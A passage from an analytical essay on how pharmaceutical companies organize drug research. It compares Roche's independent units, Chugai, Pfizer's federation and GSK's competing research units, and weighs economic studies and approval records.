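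Meanwhile, pRED had a string of expensive failures, most recently dalcetrapib, a heart drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol. The unit had lost 600 positions in a cost-cutting program that began in 2010. In June 2012 Roche announced that it would close the Nutley research site, where its scientists had invented Valium, cutting 1,000 jobs. Jean-Jacques Garaud, the head of pRED, also left. In Pink Sheet's *Research And Early Development At Roche, A Work In Progress*, his temporary replacement, Mike Burgess, discussed the "inevitable short-term hit to research productivity." After the cuts, gRED and pRED had about 2,000 people each.

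Roche's units did not have to compete for funding, but managers still took resources away from pRED because of its poor results. They did not give pRED's remaining laboratories to Genentech, though an analyst at Kepler Capital Markets asked whether "something more fundamental" was needed.

However, the 2011 sales are weak evidence for Roche's structure, because all four medicines were on the market before the 2009 purchase, while Genentech was still a listed company with outside shareholders. The sales show that Genentech had been very good at finding drugs, but not whether keeping it separate after the purchase helped.

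The later record is more mixed. The first new medicine from pRED, the blood cancer drug Gazyva, was selling slowly in 2018. Scientists in Basel discovered a later drug, Vabysmo, which treats eye diseases, according to Citeline. Its sales were 2.4 billion Swiss francs in 2023 and 1 billion in the first quarter of 2025, about 8% of the group's drug sales in that quarter, according to Roche (2025). pRED also discovered Columvi, a lymphoma drug closely related to one from gRED.

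gRED produced the cancer drugs Tecentriq and Polivy, but it also had an expensive failure of its own. It persuaded Roche to start a very large late-stage program for tiragolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, on what Oncology Pipeline calls relatively little data. The investment has not paid off.

Anyone ranking the units in 2012 would have put Genentech far ahead, and might have concluded that Roche should close pRED. Vabysmo is the best argument against closing it, but it is one drug, and a merged organization might have kept the Basel scientists and discovered it anyway. So the episode supports patience with a weak unit more clearly than it supports having two heads of research.

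Roche as a whole has done well. Roche's *Annual Report 2024* counts 21 new medicines launched in ten years, or about two a year. Schuhmacher and colleagues found an average of 0.9 approvals a year among leading companies. The periods and counting rules differ, though, and Schwan described Roche in 2013 as the world's biggest spender on research and development. According to Genentech's website, outside partners also had a part in 16 of 21 new medicines over a decade, so the internal laboratories were responsible for only some of the success.

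### Chugai, which can sell to someone else

Roche gained control of Chugai in 2002, when it merged its Japanese subsidiary into the company and took a majority of the shares. Chugai kept its name, its chief executive and its listing on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The listing gives it firmer protection than Genentech has had since 2009.

Roche holds 59.89% of Chugai's shares, according to Chugai's *Basic Approach*, and has agreed to help keep Chugai listed. Roche can nominate only a minority of the directors, and in practice chooses three of nine. Chugai does not take part in the group's cash management system and uses third-party prices in its dealings with Roche.

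Other shareholders own the remaining 40% of Chugai, so Roche can't take Chugai's discoveries on whatever terms it likes. Since 2022 a special committee has reviewed transactions in which Roche's interests might conflict with those of the other shareholders. It met three times in 2025, for 95 minutes in total, and found no transaction that harmed them.

According to Chugai's *Strategic Alliance with Roche*, Chugai gets the first chance to develop and sell Roche's products in Japan. Roche has the same right over Chugai's products everywhere except Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, once a drug has shown early signs of working in a small number of patients. Chugai earns a steady income from selling Roche's medicines in Japan, which it can spend on research, so it depends much less than gRED or pRED on funding from Roche's chief executive.

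Chugai makes the same argument for diversity as Schwan does. It says that the group's companies work independently instead of dividing up the fields, but share technologies and information about current projects early in drug discovery. Independent units can still talk to one another, although gRED and pRED scientists apparently did so little in 2011.

The arrangement has produced at least one very large success for both companies. Roche licensed the hemophilia drug Hemlibra from Chugai, and by 2024 its annual sales were about $4.5 billion. Roche also had first claim on another Chugai drug, which may sell even more, but turned it down.

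In 2018 Chugai had a pill for type 2 diabetes ready for its first human trial. It acted on the GLP-1 receptor, which helps to suppress appetite. Roche's business development team assessed the pill and decided "it wasn't a priority", according to a person close to the discussions quoted in *How Roche passed on a potential $14billion-a-year weight-loss pill*, a Financial Times article republished by Swissinfo. Roche had reason to be cautious, because another GLP-1 drug, taspoglutide, had failed in late-stage trials in 2010, and Roche had cut its investment in diabetes and obesity afterwards.

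Eli Lilly, an American competitor with long experience in diabetes, bought the rights that year for $50 million upfront and developed the pill as orforglipron. The FDA approved it for weight loss on April 1, 2026, and Lilly sells it as Foundayo, as Chugai's *Lilly’s Announcement Regarding Oral GLP-1 Foundayo™ (Orforglipron)* (2026) reports. Lilly has applied to sell it for obesity, type 2 diabetes or both in more than 40 countries, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Oral Obesity Drug Battle Is On with FDA OK for Lilly’s Orforglipron* (2026). In 2024 analysts expected annual sales of $14.4 billion by 2032. Chugai could receive up to $390 million in milestone payments, and Roche's indirect share, through its stake in Chugai, would be about $234 million at most.

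Roche changed its mind about obesity drugs in 2023 and agreed to pay up to $3.1 billion for Carmot, a developer of weight-loss drugs. Chugai, which had discovered orforglipron, licensed the Japanese rights to one of Carmot's drugs from Roche in October 2025.

One missed drug is limited evidence, because large companies turn down many early projects, most of which would have failed, and reporters rarely go back to write about those. But the case does show what Chugai's form of independence adds. When Roche said no, Chugai could seek a second opinion from the rest of the industry and take the drug to a competitor, and patients got it. Roche's two research heads offer a second opinion inside the company, but a gRED or pRED scientist whose project Roche rejects can't take it to a competitor unless Roche decides to sell it.

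### Common criteria from 2023

Thomas Schinecker succeeded Schwan in March 2023, after several of Roche's drugs had failed in late trials. Six months later he announced changes to how the company chose its projects. He wanted to have fewer costly Phase III failures while preserving what he called "R&D diversity" (quoted in Scrip's *Will CEO’s New Strategy Boost Roche’s Phase III Success?*).

Under a program named R&D Excellence, Roche compared its productivity with the rest of the industry's and reviewed its whole pipeline. It set a target that 80% of its drug candidates should have the potential to be the first of their kind or the best in their disease, then started dropping those that looked less promising. In Roche's *Q4 2023 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), Schinecker reported that the company had dropped three candidates in the third quarter of 2023 and eight in the fourth, and was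 moving the resources to projects it wanted to speed up. By April 2024 it had cut a fifth of its new drug candidates, according to pharmaphorum's *Roche says it has shed 20% of NMEs from its pipeline*.

The choices also changed the balance between diseases. In the fourth quarter Roche replaced the eight departing candidates with eight others. Fierce Biotech's *Roche, pipeline bulging from deal spree, axes 8 oncology and neurology programs* reports that the number of neurology projects fell from 18 to 12, partly because one moved to another part of the pipeline, while immunology, heart disease and metabolism gained.

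The following year Roche told investors about a single framework for managing its drug portfolio, with a common "Bar" that candidates had to clear, according to Quartr's *Roche (ROG) Bernstein's Premium Review Conference presentation summary* (2026). Roche named five fields to concentrate on: neurology, eye disease, cancer and blood disorders, immunology, and heart, kidney and metabolic disease. In 2024 it added 17 drug candidates and removed 26.

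This is closer to a contest than anything Schwan described, but it is between projects, and neither unit has to compete to survive. A gRED drug and a pRED drug presumably have to meet the same standard, and one that falls short loses its funding. If one unit's drugs kept falling short, its spending would probably shrink, but Roche has not said that it adjusts the units' budgets on that basis.

The common standard addresses the risk that each unit will be too fond of its own drugs, but it also removes some of the benefit Schwan claimed for having two heads of research. In the earlier example, two independent heads lost only a quarter of the good but unfashionable ideas. If both must use the same criteria, the loss rises back toward half, because an idea that fails in South San Francisco will fail in Basel for the same reason. Shared criteria could exclude a drug like the diabetes pill that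 "wasn't a priority" in 2018.

How much this matters depends on how early the criteria apply. The units may follow their own judgment before human trials. But once they know what kinds of candidates Roche will pay to develop, they have an obvious reason to look for those.

### What Genentech still decides

In 2024 Genentech closed its separate department for cancer immunology and merged the work with its other cancer research under one leader, Frederic de Sauvage. Ira Mellman, who had led the department, left after 17 years at Genentech. Oncology Pipeline presumed that Roche was behind the change. A Genentech spokesperson denied this, telling Fierce Biotech that the decision came from an "on-the-ground assessment" of the science, not from any Roche-wide decision about the field (*Genentech to shut down cancer immunology research department amid broader R&D rethink*).

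If Genentech is right, the episode is a good example of autonomy, since gRED was free to reorganize itself. But it used that freedom to put two groups with different approaches to cancer under one head, which Schwan had refused to do with gRED and pRED. Keeping units separate at the top of a company doesn't help preserve variety within them.

Roche still appoints a separate leader for each unit. Aviv Regev has run gRED since 2020, and Mark Dawson, a blood cancer specialist from the Peter MacCallum Cancer Centre in Australia, took over pRED in May 2026. Dawson joined Regev on Roche's enlarged executive committee, so both unit heads now help run the company that sets their priorities.

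In June 2026 Regev restructured gRED. She told staff that Genentech was closing its physiological chemistry and infectious disease teams and shrinking others, according to an internal email that Fierce Biotech describes. Three vice presidents lost their jobs, including Vishva Dixit, who had worked at the company for 29 years. Fierce Biotech's *Genentech lays off 103 alongside gRED rethink, pens $490M breast cancer collab* reports that a month later Genentech put the number of eliminated positions at 103, including cuts outside gRED. gRED continued to hire for other work.

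Genentech explained that it was aligning its investments with "our core therapeutic areas and portfolio priorities". Infectious disease is not one of the five fields Roche chose in 2024. This suggests that a unit with its own head, laboratories and methods can still end up working on whatever its owner has decided is important. It doesn't prove that Roche ordered the closure, and Regev may have reached the same conclusion by herself.

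Genentech's autonomy has therefore survived in part. gRED can decide how to attack a disease, whom to hire and which early projects to try. It has less say over which diseases take priority, what standard a drug must meet, and whether a promising drug gets a large trial. Narrowing the fields is risky, as Schwan recognized when he warned against focusing on cancer alone. An owner who picks five fields takes a smaller risk of the same kind.

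### Pfizer's short-lived federation

Pfizer's small autonomous units also had no funding rounds, but they kept their independence for a much shorter time. In October 2007 the company set up the Biotherapeutics and Bioinnovation Center near San Francisco under Corey Goodman, a neuroscientist who had co-founded two biotechnology companies. Pfizer said the center would be free to pursue its own research interests and would hand its drug candidates to the main research organization for late trials. Goodman was on the same level as the head of that organization and reported directly to the chief executive, Jeff Kindler.

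By January 2009 the center consisted of five largely independent groups. Some came from biotechnology companies that Pfizer had bought, such as Rinat, an antibody specialist, and CovX in San Diego. They kept their own names and cultures, and Goodman hoped none would ever exceed 150 people, according to In Vivo Blog's *Welcome, Wyeth, to Pfizer's Biotech Federation* (2009). CovX grew from 65 employees to 85 in its first year. Its chief scientist, Rodney Lappe, told Bigelow that it remained more or less the same as before the purchase (*San Diego's CovX and Pfizer's New Strategy For Innovation*).

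That same January, Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth for $68 billion. Goodman welcomed the deal and predicted that some of Wyeth's units would fit easily into his federation. In April, Pfizer put the center into a new biotechnology research group under Mikael Dolsten, who came from Wyeth. A Pfizer spokeswoman said that the federation would "continue as it is" and that Goodman fully supported the plan. Goodman resigned before the end of the month and declined to explain why. In Vivo Blog (2009) attributed his departure to having to report to Dolsten. Lappe took over the center.

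Goodman's units were independent because Goodman reported directly to Kindler, and Kindler could end that arrangement when a bigger deal required a simpler structure. Failed drugs were not the reason they lost their independence, since the center was only about 15 months old when the Wyeth deal came, too young for anyone to judge it by new medicines. To take away Chugai's independence, Roche would have to deal with a written agreement and the owners of 40% of Chugai's shares.

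## The case for one integrated research organization

Independence protects a research unit from its owner, but it can also keep the unit's discoveries from the rest of the company. A team working on asthma may learn something about the immune system that would help a team working on cancer. If both teams answer to the same head of research, that person has a reason to notice the connection and the authority to follow it up. If each team has its own budget and milestones, neither leader gains much by helping the other, and they may never discover the connection.

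Supporters of integration also argue that a single leadership can compare all of a company's projects, stop the weak ones and give the best ones as many people as they can use. They say units that control their own budgets tend to keep their projects going, even when a project elsewhere in the company would be a better use of the money.

*The knowledge‐incentive tradeoff* (Eklund, 2022) describes how a company that decentralizes can reward people more effectively for their own results, but less knowledge flows between its units. GSK tried to get those incentives with three-year plans and bonuses. How much it lost by doing so depends on how much drug projects benefit from one another's knowledge, which economists have tried to measure.

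### Do drug projects help each other?

*Scale, Scope, and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1996) used detailed internal data from ten American and European drug companies. According to *Productivity in Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2003), the ten companies together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, and the data covered up to 30 years between 1961 and 1990.

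Henderson and Cockburn divided each company's work into research programs, such as depression or anxiety, and counted the important patents from each program. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, but they come much sooner than medicines.

The two economists then tried to separate several reasons why a program might do well. They measured a company's scale by its total research spending, and a program's scale by the spending on that program. They measured scope by the number of programs on which a company spent at least $500,000 a year on average. They also measured how concentrated the spending was, using an index that squares each program's share of the total and adds up the results. A company with ten equal programs scores 0.1 on this index, and a company that spends everything on one program scores 1.

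A program's patent output rose with the company's total research spending, but not with the spending on the program itself. If two companies spend the same amount on depression research but one spends far more on other diseases, these results imply that the larger company's depression team should file a larger number of important patents. Companies with more varied research also filed more patents, and programs benefited from related work in their own company and in others.

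These results are good evidence that projects help each other. They fit poorly with the claim about money, because larger programs were no more productive and varied portfolios did better. A company that took the results at face value would keep many different programs running in one organization rather than stop most of them to pay for a few.

The finding on scale is less secure than those on scope and spillovers, because it appears in the 1996 article but not in an earlier version of the work. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers* (Henderson and Cockburn, 1993) reported no increasing returns to scale for companies or programs. Henderson and Cockburn thought programs in large, diversified companies benefited from sharing fixed costs, using knowledge from other programs, and being better at absorbing what others had learned. Both versions report benefits from scope and spillovers.

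In *Scale and scope in drug development*, Cockburn and Henderson (2001) returned to the same ten companies to study which of the projects that reached human trials led to an application for FDA approval. Projects were more likely to reach an application in companies that ran many programs and in companies with experience of the disease area. Total spending on development made no clear difference.

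However, the benefit of running many programs stopped being statistically significant once Cockburn and Henderson controlled for lasting differences between the companies. A company that is good at running trials may also work on many diseases, and its skill could explain its success better than its breadth does.

Danzon and colleagues got different results from newer and broader data, covering more than 1,900 compounds and 900 companies between 1988 and 2000. Companies with more experience did much better in the later trials, though the benefit shrank as experience grew. But in Phase II, there was some evidence that a drug was more likely to succeed if its developer's experience was focused rather than broad. So the evidence that variety helps is strongest for discovery, before human trials begin, which is also the stage where GSK and Roche divided their research.

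### Breadth without integration

These studies measure scope by counting a company's research programs, regardless of who runs them, so they don't compare integrated companies with divided ones. GSK would have scored as high with 11 centers competing for funds as with a single department covering the same diseases, and Roche would score high with gRED and pRED separate. The studies suggest that companies benefit from owning varied research, but a company can do that without putting all its researchers under one head.

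The spillovers between companies also weaken the case for integration. If scientists can learn from a competitor's work, then scientists in Basel can presumably learn from Genentech's. Scientists share much of this knowledge through open science. Cockburn and Henderson (2001) report in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry* that the most productive drug companies began to reward their researchers for their standing among scientists outside the company. Researchers have to publish to gain that standing, and colleagues in other units can read their papers.

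Separate units still lose the information that scientists share with colleagues but do not publish, such as which experiments failed and which compounds were toxic. None of these studies measured the value of that information.

The ten-company data also have ordinary statistical problems. Danzon and colleagues point out that much of the variation comes from changes within companies over time. Most of the companies grew and became more complex over those decades while the science improved, and the effects of these changes are easy to confuse. The data also end in 1990, before large companies relied on biotechnology firms for so many of their drugs.

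### Who controls the research budget

Two other studies directly examine how companies organize research, though they aren't limited to drug companies. *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge* (Argyres and Silverman, 2004) compares centralized and decentralized research. Laboratory directors report to corporate management in a centralized company and to the head of a division, who usually has products to sell, in a decentralized one. A division head has little reason to pay for research that mostly helps another division.

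Argyres and Silverman expected companies with centralized research to produce inventions that influenced more later technology, and patent citations supported this. Central control of the research budget added to the effect of centralized reporting lines. They also expected these companies to draw on a wider range of technologies, but those results were mixed.

A comparison of centralized and decentralized companies can't show whether centralizing changes the research, since companies that already want broad research may choose to centralize. *Organizational Change and the Dynamics of Innovation* (Argyres, Rios and Silverman, 2019) therefore followed companies as their structures changed. It used surveys from 1991 to 2000 in which research executives at 96 large companies reported how much of the research budget came from headquarters and how much from business units. It combined their answers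 with patent records, which show who invented things together.

When headquarters took over more of the budget, more inventors filed patents with colleagues they had not worked with before. Over time, a larger share of the company's inventors became linked through joint patents. Companies whose inventors were better connected then produced patents that drew on a wider range of knowledge and influenced a wider range of later work.

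The new connections accounted for only about 13% to 18% of the relationship between budget control and inventions, so most of it must have another explanation. Argyres and colleagues also don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A company might centralize its budget because it has already decided to do broader research.

Surprisingly, when companies handed control of research money back to business units, inventors' connections and inventions hardly changed. Perhaps people who have worked together stay in touch after a reorganization. If so, a company that splits up its research might not notice the harm until many of those people have left.

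These findings apply less directly to GSK than they might seem to, because both studies would probably have classed its research as centralized even at the height of its funding contest. The DPUs got their money from head office, as gRED and pRED do, and none reported to a division that sold products. Argyres and colleagues also suggest that scientists look for new collaborators in order to win money from head office. A funding contest could encourage such collaboration if the panel favored joint bids, or discourage it if the panel judged each unit on its own results.

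### GSK changes its mind

GSK provides a more direct but much less rigorous comparison. Emma Walmsley succeeded Witty as chief executive in April 2017 and soon said the company should focus on fewer, more promising drug candidates. She also wanted faster decisions and closer ties between research and the commercial side. She hired Luke Miels, who had a record of working well with researchers, to lead the commercial business. Hal Barron, Roche's former chief medical officer, took charge of research at the beginning of 2018.

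In his first hundred days or so, Barron held 40 or 50 meetings with staff, who repeatedly complained that GSK was spending a lot of money on research but few teams thought they had enough. In his first research update that July (GSK, 2018), he described an organization that spread itself thinly over many programs, made decisions by consensus and kept research apart from the commercial side.

This was strange for a company whose units had spent a decade bidding for funds. But the 2011 review had left most units in place, and most of the research and development budget was never open to bidding. Barron may also have seen the problem as worse than it was, since a new head of research who plans large changes has a reason to be hard on the old system.

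Between April 2017 and July 2018, GSK decided to stop, sell or find partners for 65 programs, 42 of which were already in human trials. The decisions freed more than 400 people, or about six per program, which fits Barron's description of a company that spread itself thinly. GSK moved them to projects that looked more promising, including an antibody against the blood cancer multiple myeloma and another against rheumatoid arthritis.

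Barron wanted to fund the projects most likely to succeed "aggressively at the expense of" the others. He quoted David Packard, the co-founder of Hewlett-Packard, as saying that more organizations die of indigestion than of starvation. The patent studies give this argument about money little support. But those studies counted patents from early research, and most of the programs that GSK dropped were in human trials. Projects cost far more at that stage, and Danzon and colleagues found some advantage in focus there.

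Barron also gave examples that support the argument about knowledge. When an analyst asked whether GSK was testing promising drugs against the wrong diseases, he agreed that the company may sometimes have pushed molecules toward particular diseases "because of where they were therapeutically discovered". GSK was developing one compound for lung disease, although animal and laboratory data suggested that it might also work against cancer. It had tested another in psoriasis, rheumatoid arthritis and bowel disease, and only later saw a possible use in the brain, a field in which GSK had not been very interested. By then it needed a new molecule that could get into the brain.

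A unit funded to work on lung disease has little reason to offer its best compound to the cancer researchers, so critics of separate units would predict cases like these. Still, Barron did not blame the DPUs for them, and a company with one research department can also miss a second use for a drug. Roche learned only by chance that MabThera worked in rheumatoid arthritis.

He had another reason to loosen the link between teams and diseases. Geneticists usually start with a disease and look for genes linked to it, but Barron also wanted to start with a gene and search for every disease linked to it. GSK had just agreed to work with 23andMe, a consumer genetics company with more than five million customers, most of whom had consented to research (Barron, 2018, *A new approach to R&D at GSK*). Such a search can point to a disease that no unit in the company studies, and Barron told the audience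 that this had happened within the past two days. In a company made up of disease units, nobody would be responsible for that result.

It is unclear when the last DPU closed. Barron's 2018 plan broke with the old approach, but he presented it as a change in how GSK chose projects and made decisions, not as the abolition of DPUs. About half of his leadership team was new within nine months, so the new people, as well as the new structure, may explain GSK's later results. Several of them stayed and were promoted. By 2026 Miels was chief executive, and Tony Wood, whom GSK had recruited from Pfizer, ran research.

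### One decision-maker or a consensus

Barron's main change to decision-making was to name one person for each important decision, who should have the right knowledge and skills and the courage not to "simply take a vote". He said he had learned this in biotechnology. His predecessors at GSK had copied biotechnology's small teams and bids for investment, but Barron thought the important thing was that somebody could decide.

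He argued that consensus keeps everyone content but rarely gives the best answer. It can also hurt unusual ideas. Suppose three executives, judging independently, each recognize a good but unconventional idea half the time. The idea has a one-in-two chance of approval if one of them decides, but only one in eight if all three must agree.

GSK had too many projects, even though requiring everyone to agree should make projects harder to approve. The company probably also needed everyone's agreement to stop a project, so one loyal supporter could keep it alive. Naming a single decision-maker would then help mostly by making projects easier to stop.

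Research on productivity supports Barron's view that the way a company makes decisions matters, but only in general terms. Henderson and Cockburn (1994), in *Measuring Competence?*, asked why some of their ten companies were more productive than others. They distinguished "component" competence (skill in particular fields) from "architectural" competence (the ability to combine those skills). Together these seemed to explain a significant part of the difference between companies. This is a reason to care about organization as well as talent, but not to prefer one decision-maker, because a committee with members from several fields may combine their knowledge better than a person who knows only some of them.

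In practice, Barron set limits on individuals' power. He kept scientific peer review, asked for commercial advice and reorganized the board that oversees the whole portfolio. The named person decided, but others could see and criticize the reasoning.

Barron also had a sensible way to judge such people. He said that GSK should celebrate a good decision even if the drug failed, and should not reward a bad decision that happened to turn out well. He aimed to raise the success rate of drugs entering human trials from about 10% to 20%, but pointed out that even if he managed it, his first three drugs might all fail. The chance of that would be about one in two.

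The same reasoning counts against a contest that judges units every three years, because a panel will often reward luck. But it also applies to an integrated company, because someone there still has to judge which failures came from good decisions, and that person may share the assumptions that led to them.

### When the one view is wrong

The most serious objection to integration is that it can spread one person's mistake through the whole organization. Barron chose to concentrate on the immune system and human genetics. He supported the choice by looking at which drugs had mattered in the past, where the scientific literature seemed to be heading and what GSK was good at. He admitted that "there are lots of different conclusions you could draw" from the history, and a different head of research might have drawn another one.

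GSK had 43 molecules in human trials at the time, and 27 of them acted on the immune system. Integration helps most in a portfolio like this, because a finding about one immune drug may be useful for many others. But if an idea the projects share is wrong, many of them will fail together.

Suppose a company runs 20 projects that all depend on one theory, which has an even chance of being right. Each project has a 20% chance of producing a medicine if the theory is right and no chance if it is wrong. The company will get two medicines on average, but it has a 51% chance of getting none. Now suppose four units run five projects each, and each unit relies on a different, unrelated theory that also has an even chance of being right. The average is still two medicines, but the chance of getting none falls to 19%.

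Spillovers raise the expected number of medicines more than they reduce the risk of getting none. If sharing knowledge raised each project's chance of success from 20% to 25%, the integrated company could expect 2.5 medicines on average. It would still have a 50% chance of getting none, because the theory could still be wrong. A company that wants the most medicines over many decades might accept that risk, but one that could not survive ten years without a success probably should not.

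A single head of an integrated research organization could back four theories, and the results from the ten drug companies suggest that variety is productive. But the variety would then depend on that person continuing to fund ideas he or she thinks are probably wrong. Schwan addressed this problem at Roche by putting someone else in charge of those ideas.

Integration can also fail less dramatically, by producing work that suits everyone only fairly well. *The Organizational Structure of Development and Firm Innovation* (Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman, 2022) studies a large information technology company it calls StarCo. In the mid-2000s, StarCo moved most of its development work from separate business units into one central unit. Few if any inventors changed location, so the main change was in who had authority over them. The researchers had access to a database of more than 60,000 inventions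 from 30 years, including those that StarCo never patented.

After the change, StarCo's developers duplicated each other's work less, as supporters of integration would expect. But each invention was also less likely to end up in a product. Yang and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a central team makes one version for several businesses, so none of them gets exactly what it needs. A small part of the development work stayed decentralized and did not show the same changes, so a company-wide trend is a less likely explanation. However, StarCo did not choose that part at random.

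Unlike an electronics product, a medicine has to work in patients rather than fit a business unit's product line. The comparison is closer for research methods. A central department that set one standard way to start projects would avoid some duplicated work, but it might not have let Hessel's DPU start with patients instead of a target.

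## Did GSK's competing units produce more medicines?

In 2003 GSK announced that its new research units, the CEDDs, were succeeding, and in 2012 it said the same of its new DPUs. Both announcements came long before the units could have produced a medicine from scratch. Most of the drugs GSK was counting have since reached the market or failed, so its claims can now be checked.

### The claims of 2003

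In February 2003, Garnier told investors that productivity had improved by "anywhere from 200% to 300%". GSK planned to start Phase II trials of 13 new compounds that year, compared with four to six per year from 1999 to 2001, according to Pink Sheet's *GSK R&D Initiative Sees Early Success* (2003). In 2002, GSK tested 25 compounds in people for the first time, up from 14 or 15 per year before the reorganization.

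These figures measure how many compounds GSK was testing, and the 13 were only a plan. They also came too early to show what the CEDDs could discover. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) cites average durations that add up to seven years from the start of a project to Phase II. A typical compound that reached Phase II in 2003 would therefore have begun in about 1996, at Glaxo Wellcome or SmithKline Beecham. The CEDDs may have sped up the development of these inherited compounds. But GSK was also bringing in more drugs from outside. In 2001 and 2002 it made 16 deals for compounds already in human trials, twice as many as in the previous two years.

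That December, GSK (2003) announced that it had 147 projects in human trials. Eighty-two were new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a new active molecule, and the rest were vaccines or new uses and versions of existing drugs. The number of new chemical entities in Phase II or later had risen from 23 to 44 in about two years. Garnier expected at least 20 of the projects to each bring in more than $1 billion a year, but The Independent's *City underwhelmed by Glaxo's $1bn blockbuster drugs* reported that investors were unimpressed. In Vivo's *R&D Productivity at GSK* concluded that it was too early to judge the CEDDs, because a lot could go wrong before the pipeline matured in 2008.

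GSK appears to have fallen well short of its targets and forecasts. It had aimed to bring more than 20 new chemical entities into Phase III within three years. In 2006 it had six compounds in Phase III, according to BioWorld. That is far below 20, though others may have entered Phase III and then failed or moved on to an application for approval. Slaoui then forecast 12 launches of new chemical entities between 2007 and 2009, as Citeline's *GSK Has 25 Potential Launches By Decade's End* reported. By Schuhmacher and colleagues' count, the FDA approved only 12 new GSK drugs in the nine years from 2006 to 2014, five of them in 2013.

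In December 2003 GSK said when it expected to seek approval for products containing seven new molecules that had not yet completed Phase III. Two of the seven became medicines: the cancer drug Tykerb and a steroid for asthma and hay fever. The other five, for depression, pain, blood clots, asthma and heart disease, did not. GSK had hoped to file for approval of the heart drug, darapladib, in 2008, but the drug was still in Phase III in early 2014 and failed later that year. Most of the seven were in or near Phase II in 2003, and about one in seven programs that enter Phase II wins approval. Two out of seven is therefore a respectable result, although GSK had picked these molecules as its most promising.

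### The claims of 2012

After the first DPU review, Witty said GSK had 15 compounds in Phase III, up from six in 2006. He expected the DPUs to deliver 30 new drug candidates within three years for Phase IIb, the later and larger part of Phase II. He also said GSK was on course to earn a 14% return on its research spending.

The increase in Phase III is little evidence of how well the DPUs worked. By the same average durations, a project takes nine and a half years to reach Phase III, so the typical compound there in 2012 would have begun in about 2002, when GSK had CEDDs. The comparison also made the DPUs look better because it started from a low point, which GSK had reached five years after introducing the CEDDs.

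The target of 30 would be a better measure of the DPUs, because their job was to bring drugs to proof of concept. GSK's *Full Year Results, 2013* (2014) reported about 40 new molecules in Phases II and III in total, but not how many the DPUs had delivered since 2012. Even if the DPUs delivered all 30, only about four would become medicines at average success rates for drugs entering Phase II.

GSK estimated its return at 13% in February 2014, close to Witty's goal. It compared the cost of research with the profits from products launched since 2011 and from those in Phase IIb or III. It used actual sales for the first three years and forecasts up to 2034, reducing the forecasts to allow for drugs that would fail. The products included vaccines and drugs licensed from other companies.

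GSK's cost figures included spending on early research from 2005 to 2007, but only spending on the middle and late stages from 2008 onward. The estimate therefore left out what the DPUs spent on finding new drug candidates. It was mostly an estimate of how well earlier discoveries would sell, and much of it still depends on future sales.

The approvals are stronger evidence in GSK's favor. The FDA approved five new GSK drugs in 2013, about a fifth of that year's total, according to Fierce Biotech's *GlaxoSmithKline reloads its pipeline with new PhIII drugs following approvals, setbacks*. Among the 13 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues compared for 2006 to 2014, only Novartis had more approvals than GSK's 12. GSK spent about $3.9 billion on research and development per approval, less than half of what Roche spent. But that figure divides spending by approvals in the same years, and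 as Schuhmacher and colleagues warn, the two do not match in time. Much of the research behind the 12 drugs took place before 2006, some of it before the CEDDs existed.

### Where the new medicines came from

Over the longer period from the start of 2013 to October 2026, the FDA approved 19 GSK drugs with a new active ingredient. The count includes drugs from ViiV, GSK's majority-owned HIV company. It excludes vaccines, which a separate division developed, and new combinations of older ingredients.

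| Origin | Medicines and year of US approval | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GSK's own laboratories, after the 2000 merger | Tafinlar (2013), Anoro (2013), Jesduvroq (2023), Lynavoy (2026) | 4 |
| Doubtful: GSK's laboratories with a partner, licensed technology or public money | Breo (2013), Blenrep (2020), Blujepa (2025), Exdensur (2025) | 4 |
| SmithKline Beecham, before the merger | Nucala (2015) | 1 |
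| Partners | Tivicay (2013), Mekinist (2013), Tanzeum (2014), Krintafel (2018), Cabenuva (2021), Utebzi (2026), Hibsago (2026) | 7 |
| Purchase of a company or a drug | Rukobia (2020), Jemperli (2021), Ojjaara (2023) | 3 |

The doubtful cases show how hard it is to say who discovered a drug. GSK's *Pipeline assets and clinical trials appendix* for the end of 2025 marks Blenrep, Blujepa and Exdensur with an asterisk, which means that a third party has a license or alliance with GSK. But GSK's scientists discovered gepotidacin, the antibiotic in Blujepa, and the US government helped pay for its development. GSK licensed a technique that makes depemokimab, the asthma antibody in Exdensur, last longer in the body.

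Blenrep (belantamab mafodotin), a treatment for multiple myeloma, is an antibody joined to a cell poison. Journal for Clinical Studies' *GlaxoSmithKline jumps into myeloma with ‘homemade’ anti-BCMA drug Blenrep* reports that GSK's head of cancer research called it the company's first "homemade" new cancer product. But the technology that links the two parts came from Seattle Genetics, and BioWa licensed GSK the method for producing the antibody, according to GSK's *Pivotal DREAMM-2 study demonstrated a clinically meaningful overall response rate*.

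A missing asterisk doesn't prove that GSK discovered a drug, either. The cough drug camlipixant has none, although GSK got it by buying Bellus Health in 2023. GSK's own labels have also changed over time. Tivicay came out of a partnership with the Japanese company Shionogi. In 2003, Pink Sheet listed that partnership as one of four additional CEDDs that GSK had formed with partners. By that definition, a CEDD discovered one of GSK's most successful drugs.

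GSK's laboratories produced 47% of the 19 medicines if all four doubtful drugs and Nucala count as its own discoveries, and 26% if the doubtful ones count as outside discoveries. Large companies found about 35% of their new drugs in-house between 2015 and 2021, which is within that range. GSK looks better on total approvals, with about 1.4 a year against an average of 0.9 for leading companies between 2006 and 2022, but more than half of its drugs came from partners and purchases.

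Tracing a drug to a particular unit is even harder. The three drugs from GSK's laboratories that won approval in 2013 must have begun under the CEDDs, because no DPU could have taken a drug from first idea to approval in five years. The other five, Blenrep, Jesduvroq, Blujepa, Exdensur and Lynavoy, might have come from DPUs.

Jesduvroq's active ingredient, daprodustat, treats anemia in kidney disease by blocking a group of enzymes. In 2014, GSK named work on those enzymes as an example of what the DPUs were doing. This suggests that a DPU worked on the drug, but the project may have started earlier, in a CEDD. Gepotidacin may also have begun in a CEDD, since it was approaching Phase III by 2014.

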